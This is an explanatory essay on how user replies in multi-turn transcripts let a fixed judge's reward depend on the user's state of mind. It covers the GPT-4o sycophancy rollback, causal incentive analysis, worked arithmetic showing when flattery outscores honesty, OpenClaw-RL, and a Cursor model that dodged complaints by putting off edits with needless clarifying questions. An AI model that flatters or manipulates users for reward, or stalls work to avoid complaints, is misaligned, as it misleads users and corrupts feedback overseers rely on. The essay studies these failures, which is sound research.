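# How user replies in a transcript tie a fixed judge's reward to the user's state of mind

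## How a conversation becomes a reward, and why a fixed judge is used

Reinforcement learning trains a program by rating what it does. A person or another program gives each result a number, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the program so that highly rated behaviour becomes more common. Companies that build chat assistants, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude), use it late in training, after the language model has learned to write. Much of an assistant's manner comes from this stage, including how readily it agrees with people.

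The rating can come from the user, usually as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or from an outside judge, human or model, who only reads the transcript. Developers have reason to distrust users' ratings, which makes an outside judge with fixed standards appealing. However, that judge still reads the user's thanks and complaints, which depend on what the user has come to feel and believe, partly because of the assistant's messages.

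### Policy, reward and reward model

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every message the assistant might write next, given the conversation so far. Lambert (2025) describes the training loop in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, a scorer rates them, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that answers with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely. This repeats, often for thousands of batches. Most set-ups add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, which limits how much training can change the policy but doesn't change how the scorer rates answers.

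The score is the update's only information about an answer's merits, so if a false answer and a true one earn the same score, training reinforces both.

People cannot rate every answer in such a loop, so developers usually train a reward model to stand in for them. Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model learns to give each answer a score r, so that the probability of an annotator preferring answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is a curve that turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1, with equal scores giving even odds. After training, the reward model scores answers without the annotators, but if they favored long or flattering answers, it can pass that bias on to the policy.

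### One turn and many turns

In the standard version of this method, a training episode lasts one turn, with one prompt, one answer and one score. The prompts come from a ready-made dataset. Even when a prompt is a long conversation, its earlier messages are fixed text, and the policy's answer has no effect on the next prompt. Similarly, the usual preference datasets contrast answers only at the final turn, according to *MUSIC* (2025), a paper on reward models for longer conversations.

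In many-turn training, the policy writes several messages, a user replies between them, and the conversation is scored as a whole. We write the conversation as u₁, m₁, u₂, m₂, …, where each u is a user message and each m is an assistant message. A one-turn reward r(u₁, m₁) depends on only one user message, which is fixed before the policy writes anything. In a many-turn reward R(u₁, m₁, u₂, m₂, …), the scorer also reads u₂, which the user writes in reply to m₁, so the policy can influence it.

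Developers have good reasons to base rewards on more than one turn. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) argues that one-turn rewards make assistants passive. The model responds to a vague request with a finished answer because a clarifying question earns little reward by itself. To estimate the value of a message, the system continues the conversation for a few turns with a user simulator, a language model that plays a user with a goal. The reward is the average score of the resulting conversations. The score adds success at the user's task to a language-model judge's mark between 0 and 1 for qualities such as interactivity, and subtracts a penalty for length. In a trial with 201 crowdworkers who wrote documents with an assistant's help, the method raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%.

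*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes how many methods now train models on whole interactions in this way, for tasks such as web research and using software tools. These methods often give one reward for the entire sequence, which makes it hard to tell which step earned it. If a conversation scores well because the user ended up delighted, earlier assistant messages can share the credit, including any that only put the user in a good mood.

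### The user's rating and the reader's rating

A training reward is rater-based if the user who took part in the conversation gives the score, and transcript-based if the score depends only on the transcript. A fixed judge is a scorer that takes no part in the conversation and does not change because of it.

In an invented exchange, a tenant writes, "My landlord is keeping my deposit because the carpet is worn. Can he do that?" The assistant answers, "No. Ordinary wear is his cost, and landlords who try this are counting on you not to know your rights." The tenant replies, "I knew it. Thank you, you're the first one to be straight with me."

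The tenant has seen the carpet and knows whether it is merely thin or has a burn by the window that they did not mention. They probably do not know tenancy law, which is why they asked, so their thumbs-up is weak evidence that the answer was right. It is better evidence of the user state, meaning what they feel, believe, want and trust at that moment. In this case, the user state includes relief, a new suspicion of the landlord and somewhat more trust in the assistant.

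A fixed judge who reads the three messages may well know the law. The judge has never seen the carpet, has no deposit at stake and has no reason to feel vindicated, but can read the tenant's last message, in which the tenant seems satisfied with the help.

Some arrangements fall between the two. In an early Anthropic interface that Lambert reproduces, a paid worker chats with the model and picks the better of two answers during the conversation, so the rater is also the user. In a question inspired by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, Lambert asks whether the person who writes the prompt should also rate the answers. The worry is sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with their stated beliefs at the expense of the truth. Splitting the roles is awkward during a live conversation, which has to continue in real time, but easy if the judge reads the transcript later.

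### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of user ratings going wrong involves GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished rolling out an update to it on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday the company could see that the model was far too sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

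OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and that the relative weights of these signals shape the models' behaviour. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes in the update together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

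The arithmetic behind such a shift is simple. Suppose that a flattering answer scores one point lower than a frank one on the primary signal and two points higher on the thumbs signal. As soon as the thumbs signal carries more than half the weight of the primary one, the flattering answer has the higher total, and training favours it. Nobody needs to have changed the primary signal at all. (These numbers are invented; OpenAI gave none.)

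It is unclear how much of the damage the clicks caused. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, and OpenAI wrote only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It also said the feedback is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

User approval also influenced the decision to release the model. OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but users liked it in A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users and compare the results, and OpenAI went with the users. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that, according to four employees, users preferred the answers of the winning candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. A test based on user approval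 was unlikely to catch the sycophancy, because user approval had helped to produce it.

In its first statement on the affair, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A click reflects the user's state of mind at one moment, and that state of mind may itself be what has gone wrong.

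Data from another company show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) classified more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or value judgments, or lead the user to act against their own values. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this got a higher share of thumbs-ups than the average conversation, as did those in which users had visibly taken on false beliefs. The share was well below average when users had acted on the assistant's words in ways that did not fit their values, often with signs of regret. This suggests that harm lowers ratings only when users notice it. However, the finding is a correlation among people who chose to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer.

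### What a fixed judge reads

The obvious remedy is to have a language model do the rating instead of the user. It can judge answers from written instructions at a much lower cost than human annotators. Lambert reprints a well-known set of instructions that tell the judge to be impartial and to disregard the order and length of the answers. They don't mention the user's thanks, and don't need to, because the judge sees only one question and two answers, and nothing that came afterwards.

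OpenAI moved in this direction after the GPT-4o affair. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI scored the model's responses in realistic conversations for sycophancy and used that score as a reward. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early live traffic, sycophantic responses became 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. These gains are large, but sycophancy was a fault the scorer had been instructed to detect.

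A judge built for a more general purpose has less effect on how often an assistant gives troubling answers. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 synthetic prompts that tempt an assistant to take over a user's judgment, sampled 32 answers to each, and used a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers to choose among them. Choosing from more candidates did not much change how common the troubling answers were. That is a better result than the thumbs data would suggest, but it means the reward model does not protect users from such answers. This reward model also scored each answer without seeing a user's reply to it.

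A many-turn transcript includes the user's reactions, which are the parts of a user's message that respond to the assistant's last one, such as thanks, a correction or a complaint. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the opening one in 109 real conversations and found that feedback made up more than half of the user messages at later turns. Most of it was negative. Praise did not always mean that the assistant had responded well. In a larger sample, users tended to praise a model for going along with improper requests, and some used praise to coax it into harmful tasks.

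If a judge gives these reactions any weight, the user state affects the score through what the user writes. Some training systems take the reward directly from the user's next message. Either way, the assistant may have an incentive to shape the user, meaning that it can get a higher expected reward by changing the user state. If the assistant had begun by asking the tenant whether the damage went beyond ordinary wear, that would have been the better reply, because the case depends on the answer, but it could easily have drawn an irritated "I just want a yes or no."

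Telling the judge to ignore all user reactions would discard useful information, because many reactions are well founded and a complaint can reveal an error that a capable judge misses on its own. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) planted errors in good answers and asked models to repair them, with and without a simulated user's complaint. A small model fixed 42.7% of the errors without the complaint and 77.9% with it; a larger model fixed 86.3% and 95.6%. A strong language-model judge then compared the two revisions, without seeing the complaint, in cases where only the revision that used the complaint had fixed the error. It picked the larger model's correct revision just 54.6% of the time. With complaints from real conversations, it picked the correct revision 34% of the time, though the automatic check of whether those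 errors were fixed agreed only weakly with human annotators.

A reaction can be deserved, mistaken or induced. The tenant's thanks are deserved if the carpet is only worn and local rules make the landlord pay for wear. They are mistaken if the local rules are different and the tenant believes the wrong answer in good faith. They are induced if they come from the remark about scheming landlords, which turned a question about a carpet into a grievance and cast the assistant as an ally. The same thanks can be partly deserved and partly induced. Sometimes the transcript contains enough information to settle which it is. If the tenant had named a city, for example, the judge could have checked the rule. But here the tenant's words are the same in every case, and the judge cannot inspect the carpet or know what the tenant would have written if the assistant had not brought up the landlord's motives.

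## The path from the user's state through the reply to the score

The assistant's first message to the tenant affects the judge's score both directly and through the tenant's answer. A diagram shows what holding the judge fixed does and doesn't change.

### The chain in words and symbols

Let m₁ be the assistant's message, s the user state after reading it, u₂ the user's reply, T the transcript and R the score. An arrow means that one thing causally affects the next:

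m₁ → s → u₂ → T → R

The tenant reads that landlords "are counting on you not to know your rights" and becomes relieved and suspicious (m₁ → s). In that state, they thank the assistant instead of asking a question (s → u₂). The reply goes into the transcript word for word (u₂ → T), and the judge scores the transcript (T → R). The transcript also contains the assistant's own words, which creates a shorter path, m₁ → T → R. Developers want training to work through this shorter path.

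The assistant's message, the tenant's earlier beliefs and the condition of the carpet all influence s. The assistant cannot change the last two, so the tenant's reply can carry information about whether the answer was good.

If the user gives the score, an extra arrow runs directly from s to R. Two tenants could type the same reply and click different buttons because one was in a better mood. A fixed judge removes this arrow. It computes the score from the transcript alone, R = f(T), and f stays the same throughout training, so two users who write the same words after the same messages get the same score whatever they feel. But their feelings still affect what they write, so the path s → u₂ → T → R remains.

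Some user simulators explicitly model the link between the user's state and the reply. *TRACER* (2026) uses annotated human dialogues to train a simulator that produces a rationale and a numerical intent score with each reply. The intent score represents part of the user's state. An assistant trained against such a simulator could in principle get a higher reward by changing the intent score, but *TRACER* doesn't test this because it trains only the simulator.

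### The instrumental control incentive

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, used diagrams of this sort to work out what an agent has reason to observe or control. A causal influence diagram marks some variables as decisions, which the agent makes, some as utilities, whose expected total the agent tries to maximise, and the rest as chance variables. In the chain above, m₁ is the decision, R is the utility and everything between them is chance. A model adds numbers to the graph's arrows, such as how likely a grateful reply is in each user state and how many points the judge gives for it.

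Under the 2019 paper's definition, an agent has an incentive to control a variable whenever it would gain from being able to set that variable at will. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that this is too broad, because a chess program would always have an incentive to control whether its opponent resigned immediately, even with no means of doing so. They replaced it with a definition that counts only influence the agent actually has. *Agent Incentives* (2021) calls this an instrumental control incentive.

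The definition starts from an optimal policy, meaning one with the highest possible expected utility. Take a situation c that can arise and the decision the policy makes in it. Now suppose that a variable X takes the value it would have had under some other decision d, while everything else still responds to the decision actually made. If expected utility changes, the agent's influence on X matters to its success. In symbols, there is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, there is some situation c and some alternative decision d such that

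E[U(X_d) | c] ≠ E[U | c]

where X_d is the value X would take under d, and U(X_d) is the utility with X set to that value.

Everitt, Fox and colleagues put this more simply in *Incentives from a causal perspective*. They suppose that the agent has two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through X and one that affects it in every other way. If the first copy makes a difference to utility, there is an instrumental control incentive on X. In the tenant's case, X is the user's state. The transcript would contain a careful answer, but the tenant would feel and reply as if they had read the one about scheming landlords. If this changes the score, there is an instrumental control incentive on the user's state.

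This is a precise counterpart of the incentive to shape the user, and it covers welcome influence too. An assistant that calms a panicking user, who can then describe the problem properly, also gains its reward through the user's state.

Checking the definition directly requires all the numbers, but the graphical criterion can be checked from the arrows alone. *Agent Incentives* proves that a single-decision diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a directed path (one that follows the arrows forwards) runs from the decision through X to the utility.

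Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, gives a short proof. If there is no path from the decision through X to the utility, then either the decision cannot change X or X cannot change the utility, so giving X the value it would have had under another decision makes no difference. If there is a path, the proof needs only one example that produces the incentive. Suppose the decision is 0 or 1, each variable on the path copies the one before it, and the utility equals the last copy. The only optimal decision is then 1, and setting X to the value it would have had under 0 reduces the utility from 1 to 0.

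So a path is necessary for an incentive but not sufficient. Carey notes that nobody has established how often the incentive exists when the graph contains a path, and that the graph does not show how strong the incentive is.

The path m₁ → s → u₂ → T → R runs through the user's state, so that state meets the criterion with a fixed judge, just as it does when the user gives the rating. The carpet also affects the reply, but no message can change the carpet, so it does not meet the criterion.

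Ward, Everitt and colleagues, in *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*, apply the criterion to models trained on human ratings. A rater has to read the output before rating it, so the rater's preferences lie on the path from behaviour to feedback, even in a single-step interaction. Giving the rater a helper that points out mistakes may make manipulation harder, but it doesn't remove the path. Likewise, a better fixed judge may give the tenant's thanks less weight, but the thanks still affect the score unless that weight is zero.

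For single-step interactions, a fixed judge does better than a user who rates the answer. If the transcript ends with the assistant's answer, what the user feels afterwards can't enter it and so can't affect the judge's score.

The criterion is stated for a single decision, but a longer conversation contains several. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to handle this. One is to treat the whole policy as a single decision that determines every message at once. This suits training, where the algorithm adjusts one policy that writes all the messages, but it does not show which message an incentive belongs to. The other is to analyze one message while holding fixed the rules for choosing the others.

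The result then depends on the other messages. Carey gives the example of a combination lock that opens on 9, 9, where the second digit matters only if the first is right. Similarly, a remark that wins the tenant's trust may earn no reward unless a later message draws on that trust. Checking one message at a time can still safely rule out an incentive. Carey proves that if no path exists when the other decisions are treated as chance, there is no incentive at that decision, whatever policy the other decisions follow. The assistant's last message is the clearest example if the transcript ends there, because no user reply follows it.

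### Three routes from the reply to the score

The arrows from u₂ to R cover three different things that a reply can do.

A user's reaction can be evidence of an answer's quality. The tenant knows about the carpet and the judge does not, so the judge can reasonably think better of an answer that the tenant accepts. As an example with invented figures, suppose the judge gives even odds that the answer is right, and that in ordinary transcripts users express thanks after 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, thanks should raise the judge's estimate from 50% to about 64%. Now suppose training produces a policy whose users express thanks after 90% of its answers, right or wrong. Thanks is then no longer evidence of quality and the estimate should stay at 50%, but a fixed judge still adds the same 14 points because it does not adjust to the change.

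A user's reaction can also change how the judge reads the rest of the transcript. "You're the first one to be straight with me" makes the sentence about landlords look frank. If the tenant had written "you're just guessing", the same sentence might look overconfident. The tone of the reply could have this effect even if the judge drew no conclusion from what the tenant knows and had no doubt about the law.

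The rest of the reply matters as well, because the user's next request decides how hard the remaining conversation will be. A tenant who feels vindicated may ask for a stern letter to the landlord, which an assistant can write well. A tenant who has been asked about damage may answer that there is a burn by the window, that they took no photographs and that the lease mentions professional cleaning. The assistant now has a much harder problem and will probably score lower on it. This route runs through the assistant's own later messages:

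m₁ → s → u₂ → m₂ → T → R

A judge who ignored all thanks and complaints would close the first two routes, evidence and tone, but leave this one open. The judge cannot reasonably ignore the request too, because the answer makes no sense without it. Deleting u₂ from the transcript would not close the route either, because m₂ would remain, and the assistant wrote m₂ in response to u₂.

Current training methods give early messages some of the credit for what happens later. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains an assistant against a frozen user simulator. For each task it samples a group of complete conversations and uses their task rewards, measured relative to the group, to assign credit to the assistant's individual turns. Comparing conversations about the same task corrects for tasks that are hard from the start but not for difficulty that arises along the way, so an opening message that leads to easy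 requests can look better than one that uncovers a hard problem. The algorithm leaves the user's words out of the loss, so the assistant isn't trained to write them, but they remain in the history that it responds to.

How much a user says can affect what an assistant is able to achieve. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) keeps the task and the reward the same and varies only how much of the simulated user's reply reaches the assistant. The cuts remove information that the reward depends on. Training with these less forthcoming users did not serve such users better than training with fully forthcoming ones. The experimenters cut the replies after the simulated user had written them, so the assistant was not responsible for the missing information. Outside the experiment, though, an assistant's manner can make a user more or less willing to explain.

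Some influence through the next request is legitimate. A good clarifying question makes the rest of a conversation easier because it brings out what the user needs, and Wu and colleagues' method rewards such questions by counting what follows them. Asking the tenant about the damage and flattering the tenant both change the next message, but they differ in whether the easier conversation is also more useful.

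### What flattery costs and what it earns

An invented example gives a feel for the sizes involved. An honest message has quality 0.8 and draws thanks with probability 0.5. A flattering message has quality 0.6 and draws thanks with probability 0.9. The judge's score is

score = quality + w × thanks

where thanks is 1 or 0 and w is the reaction weight, the amount by which the score changes when only the reaction changes. The honest message has an expected score of 0.8 + 0.5w and the flattering one has 0.6 + 0.9w. Flattery gives up 0.2 in quality for an extra 0.4 in the probability of thanks, so it pays once w exceeds 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. A judge would have to value a word of thanks at more than half of a full quality mark, which seems a lot.

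Moods last longer than one message, however. Suppose that the user stays well disposed for five reactions, each with a 0.9 chance of thanks where it would have been 0.5, and that the assistant's later answers are as good as they would have been anyway. The loss of 0.2 happens once. The gain is now 5 × 0.4 = 2 expected expressions of thanks, so the threshold falls to 0.2/2 = 0.1. With w = 0.3, honesty wins if there is one reaction, by 0.95 to 0.87, and loses if there are five, by 1.55 to 1.95. In general, flattery pays when

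w > Δq / (n × Δp)

where Δq is the quality lost, Δp the rise in the chance of thanks and n the number of reactions over which it lasts.

Averaging the score over the turns doesn't change the threshold, because it divides the loss and the gain by the same number. The threshold returns to 0.5 if the judge counts thanks only once per conversation, or if the assistant has to flatter again before every reaction, with the same loss each time. If the effect of the flattery halves with each reaction, the five reactions bring 0.775 extra expressions of thanks and the threshold is about 0.26.

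A longer conversation can also count against flattery. If the user discovers the flattery and the chance of thanks drops to 0.3 for the remaining four reactions, the flattering message brings 2.1 expected expressions of thanks and the honest one 2.5, so no positive w makes flattery worthwhile. This agrees with the rating data from Sharma and colleagues, where approval was low among users who had acted on the assistant's words and often regretted it. But this effect requires the user to find out before the conversation ends. The tenant may learn the truth from a deposit tribunal two months later, after the transcript has been scored.

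Outright flattery shapes a user at a large loss in quality. A little extra warmth might lower quality by only 0.01 and raise the chance of thanks from 0.5 to 0.7, which is a net gain from a single reaction when w exceeds 0.05. A policy under this kind of pressure would therefore probably start with habits that lower quality only slightly, and many people would not object to some of them.

These thresholds concern only thanks. Even with w = 0, flattery can score higher than honesty by affecting what the user asks next. If the flattered user asks something easy that the assistant answers with quality 0.9, and the user who got the honest reply asks something hard that it answers with quality 0.6, the totals are 1.5 for flattery and 1.4 for honesty.

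### When the path carries no incentive

In this example, the instrumental control incentive exists for any w other than zero, even below the threshold at which flattery becomes the better choice. With w = 0.3 and a single reaction, the honest message is the better choice and has an expected score of 0.95. If the message stayed honest but the user were in the state that flattery would have produced, the expected score would be 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 1.07. The two scores differ, so the incentive exists by definition. Below the threshold, the assistant does best by being honest, but it would still gain from a happier user if it could get one while losing less score elsewhere.

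The incentive is absent if any arrow on the path is missing. An arrow is missing when the user's messages are fixed text from a dataset, or when the transcript ends before the user can respond. Designers can also remove an arrow deliberately. For recommender systems, *Agent Incentives* suggests rewarding predicted clicks instead of real ones, and Carey describes path-specific objectives, which score the reaction of a hypothetical user the system has not influenced.

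It can also be absent when every arrow is present, if a change at one step makes no difference at the next. Every message the assistant could write may leave the user in the same state, or the user may type the same reply in any state. The judge may also give every reply the same score, with the rest of the conversation equally hard in each case. Effects can also cancel out, for instance if contented users express more thanks but ask harder questions. That balance would be fragile, since any change in the users or in the judge's weights could upset it.

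An assistant can still influence the user after its incentive to do so is removed. Carey separates influence that helps an agent reach its goal from influence that is a side effect. A recommender that picks persuasive videos only because people already want to click on them might still shift those people's views. Likewise, an assistant might anger the tenant because it learned a combative style from its training text, even if the tenant's anger earned it no reward.

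Having no incentive to change users is also different from having an incentive to keep them as they are. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, consider having no incentive often preferable, because people should be free to change their minds in response to good arguments and evidence.

### Incentives that a learner acts on

The criterion describes what an optimal policy would gain, but real training produces a less than optimal one. Krueger and colleagues studied when a learning algorithm picks up an incentive that its designers did not intend it to follow. In their terms, an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed to a learner that would, with enough capacity and training, come to show the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. A learner pursues the incentive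 if it actually behaves that way. Failure to pursue it proves little by itself, because the learner may have had too little data or another incentive may have been stronger.

Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a program's inputs caused by the program's own behaviour. A recommender that has to predict clicks can improve its predictions, but it can also make its users more predictable by changing their interests or driving away those who are hard to predict. For a chat assistant, the equivalent would be a change in the replies and requests it receives.

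To tell hidden incentives from revealed ones, they built two very small environments in which a learner could easily pursue an incentive revealed to it. In the supervised test, a program predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes trivial to predict. The program can therefore reduce its later error by making a bad guess now.

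The reinforcement learning test is a prisoner's dilemma that a program plays against its past self. Cooperating lowers the program's score by half a point in the current round and raises it by one point in the next. A program that always cooperates averages zero points per round, and one that always defects averages minus a half. The designers instructed the program to maximize only its score in the current round, so it should defect, and it fails the test if it mostly cooperates. The flattery example has the same structure, because the assistant gives up some quality now and receives thanks later.

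Ordinary learning algorithms nearly always passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%, and makes small random changes to their settings. The reward and the learners' short-sighted objective stayed the same. With large populations, the learners often failed, and they failed more often when the replacements were more frequent.

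Part of the reason is that selection uses results from a longer period than the learners do. When the team replaced the population method with an outer algorithm that maximised total reward, cooperation appeared again only if the total covered more than one step.

This does not explain why population-based training failed even with selection after every step. The team attributes that failure to a correlation between cooperation and reward. A program that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a moment ago, so cooperation tends to occur together with the reward that earlier cooperation earned. To check this, they used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, with no population and no regard for future rewards. In 10 of 30 runs the program settled into cooperating most of the time. These runs began in a state of cooperation, with one artificial memory of a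 bad result from defecting. Without this starting point, the program always learned to defect. The Q-learning result therefore proves that this kind of failure can happen but is poor evidence that it is common.

The third experiment was a toy news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article always increased that user type's interest in its topic, and user types that liked what they saw came back more often. Some drift was built in, and the experiment tested whether the training method would increase it. Across 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner and made users' interests change faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster, and after a few hundred steps usually only one type was left. The extra drift appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Below that level, population-based training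 produced less drift than ordinary training. In this environment, at least, a recommender had to be fairly accurate before it benefited from changing its users.

The researchers also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that a learner does not stay to collect the benefits of its earlier actions. In the two small tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the ordinary level, though with small populations and very frequent selection the programs still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping did not work in the news recommender. In conversation, the equivalent would be giving each user a different assistant after every message. That would not help if all the assistants were copies of one policy and shared one reward for the whole conversation.

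These are toy environments from 2020, and none contains a language model or a judge. They are relevant to chat assistants mainly because of what kept the incentive hidden, which was that the ordinary learners' objective ignored later steps. One-turn training of an assistant has the same property. Many-turn training with a reward for the whole conversation removes it by design. The algorithm credits early messages with later results, so it can connect a flattering opening with the thanks that follow without an unusual outer loop. The policy still has to write some flattering messages during training before the algorithm can reinforce them, and the penalty for drifting from the starting model limits large changes. Experiments on trained models are needed to show whether they overcome these obstacles.

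Whether there is an incentive also depends on which part of the system the diagram treats as the agent. Carey gives the example of a Q-learner whose actions affect its future surroundings. If the agent is the whole learner, there is an instrumental control incentive on those surroundings. If the agent is only the part that picks the action with the highest estimated value, the effect on the surroundings is a side effect, even though the machine is the same. The value estimates already include the rewards from earlier actions that changed the surroundings. Similarly, an assistant's one-turn reward could already include the benefit of earlier replies that changed the user's state, if the reward came from a model fitted to the outcomes of whole conversations.

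Choosing between finished models is also an outer loop. OpenAI released the April 2025 version of GPT-4o because users liked it in A/B tests, so the company selected among candidates by user approval, regardless of the reward used to train each one. This selection is weaker than in the populations Krueger and colleagues used, because there are few candidates and long gaps between rounds. But if a company trains every candidate on one-turn scores and then chooses the version with the most contented users, the users' state of mind still affects which policy is kept.

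## Rewards taken from the user's next message

Some training systems score each assistant message by the user message that follows it, instead of having a judge score the whole conversation. They wait for the user's actual reply rather than predicting it in advance, as some reward models do, and use it as the main or only evidence for the reward.

User replies are a useful source of reward because a deployed assistant receives them all day at no extra cost, while few users use rating buttons. A reply can explain what went wrong, which a thumbs-down can't, and it comes from the person the assistant is meant to help. Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, argued that asking people to rate conversations is unnatural and cumbersome, and that learning from their replies would scale better. The planted-error tests by Don-Yehiya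 and colleagues showed that replies also contain information that models lack.

### OpenClaw-RL's vote on each message

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains a personal assistant while people use it. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own computer and can read and edit files. When the user replies or a software tool returns a result, a separate judge model receives the assistant's last message and that reply or result. The judge votes +1, 0 or −1, and if it votes several times, the majority decides the reward.

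Under the published prompt, the judge decides whether the assistant fulfilled the user's intent, using the next message as evidence. It votes +1 if the task moved forward, for example if the user says thanks or moves on, −1 if the user asks for another attempt, wants something changed or rephrases the request, and 0 if the user sends an unrelated follow-up that doesn't show either. The prompt defines every change request as negative feedback, even though a user may ask for a change because a good answer gave them a new idea. Explicit thanks are rare in real logs, so most positive votes based on user replies probably come from users moving on.

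The judge's prompt doesn't include the user's original request. The judge can often infer the request from the answer, but it cannot check the answer against the actual request, so its vote mostly classifies the user's reaction. The prompt also has the judge classify the reaction before voting. For tool-using mathematics tasks, Wang and colleagues use a different prompt that includes the problem and the earlier steps.

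The tenant's "I knew it. Thank you" would earn the first answer a +1 whether the carpet is worn or burnt. If the assistant had instead asked about damage and the tenant had snapped "I just want a yes or no", the judge would probably have read the reply as a restated request and voted −1.

Unlike the score in the earlier flattery example, this vote has no separate term for quality. If thanks count as +1 and every other reply as 0, the honest message has an expected reward of 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9, so flattery earns more on average from a single reaction. Quality affects the reward only if the user notices a fault and objects in the next message.

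Two features of the method reduce this problem. First, the vote applies only to the message just before the reply, so an opening compliment isn't rewarded for thanks it prompts three turns later. Second, a user who is cheerful whatever the assistant writes doesn't bias the training. Many algorithms compare several answers to the same prompt, but a live user sees only one, so OpenClaw-RL applies the vote directly, making the message more likely after a +1 and less likely after a −1. If the vote doesn't depend on the message, these changes cancel out on average. The part of the reaction that the message caused still affects training, and it includes both satisfaction with a correct answer and pleasure at a flattering one.

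### Hints from corrections

A vote reduces a reply such as "you should have checked the file first" to a single number. OpenClaw-RL therefore extracts a second signal, which Wang and colleagues call directive. The judge decides whether the reply contains information that could have improved the assistant's message. If so, it writes a hint of one to three sentences. The system adds the hint to the original prompt and compares the probability the model assigns to each part of its message with and without the hint.

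At each position in the message, the algorithm takes the four tokens (words or pieces of words) that the policy found most likely. For each token v it computes

Δ(v) = log π(v | prompt + hint) − log π(v | prompt)

where π is the probability the model assigns. The algorithm cuts off Δ at −1 and 1 so that no single token dominates the update. Tokens with a positive Δ become more likely, and those with a negative Δ less likely. The judge writes three candidate hints, and the algorithm keeps the one that changes the model's lists of likely tokens the least. Wang and colleagues found that choosing hints at random made training slower and less stable.

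The combined loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

L = w₁ × L(vote) + w₂ × L(hint)

with both weights equal to 1. Every reply that draws a clear vote contributes to the first term, while only replies with a usable correction contribute to the second.

The user's state of mind can affect both terms, but in different ways. "Thanks, looks good" earns a positive vote and no hint, so the hint term gives the assistant no reward for drawing praise. But the hint term can teach the assistant a user's mistake. If the tenant wrongly insisted that landlords must repaint every year, the judge could turn this into a hint, because it is prompted to assess whether the reply is useful in hindsight, not whether the user is right. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that misleading corrections could poison the model and that live training would need stronger filtering.

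### Results with simulated users

Wang and colleagues tested the system with three simulated users who worked on school mathematics problems. A student wanted answers that didn't look machine-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading comments, and a teacher wanted friendly ones. The users did not mention these preferences in the first message of a session. Wang and colleagues counted how many sessions it took for the assistant's first response to meet the preference in three consecutive sessions. They compared the combined method with each of its two parts and with Mem0 and Cognee, which store information from past sessions instead of retraining the model.

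| Method | Average sessions, one model for all three users | Average sessions, one model per user |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Votes only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

The combined method clearly performed best when the three users shared a model, but it only matched the memory tools when each user had a separate model. These results show that a few replies can quickly change an assistant's behavior, and that one user's replies can change it for other users.

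The experiments don't show whether the assistant would learn to shape its users, because prompts fixed the simulated users' preferences. Simple features of the text, such as a length of at least 100 tokens or a phrase like "well done!", decided whether an answer met those preferences. The student's published prompt also differs from the description of the experiment in that it calls for clear explanations and rules out requests to hide the AI's help.

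Companies already train models on live use. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, reports that such training reduced dissatisfied follow-ups to its Composer 1.5 model by 3.13% in an A/B test. The model's edits also stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, which suggests a real improvement. But an assistant can also avoid complaints by doing less. According to daily.dev's summary of Cursor's post, the model at one point learned to put off edits by asking unnecessary clarifying questions.

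### Learning from the follow-up without a judge

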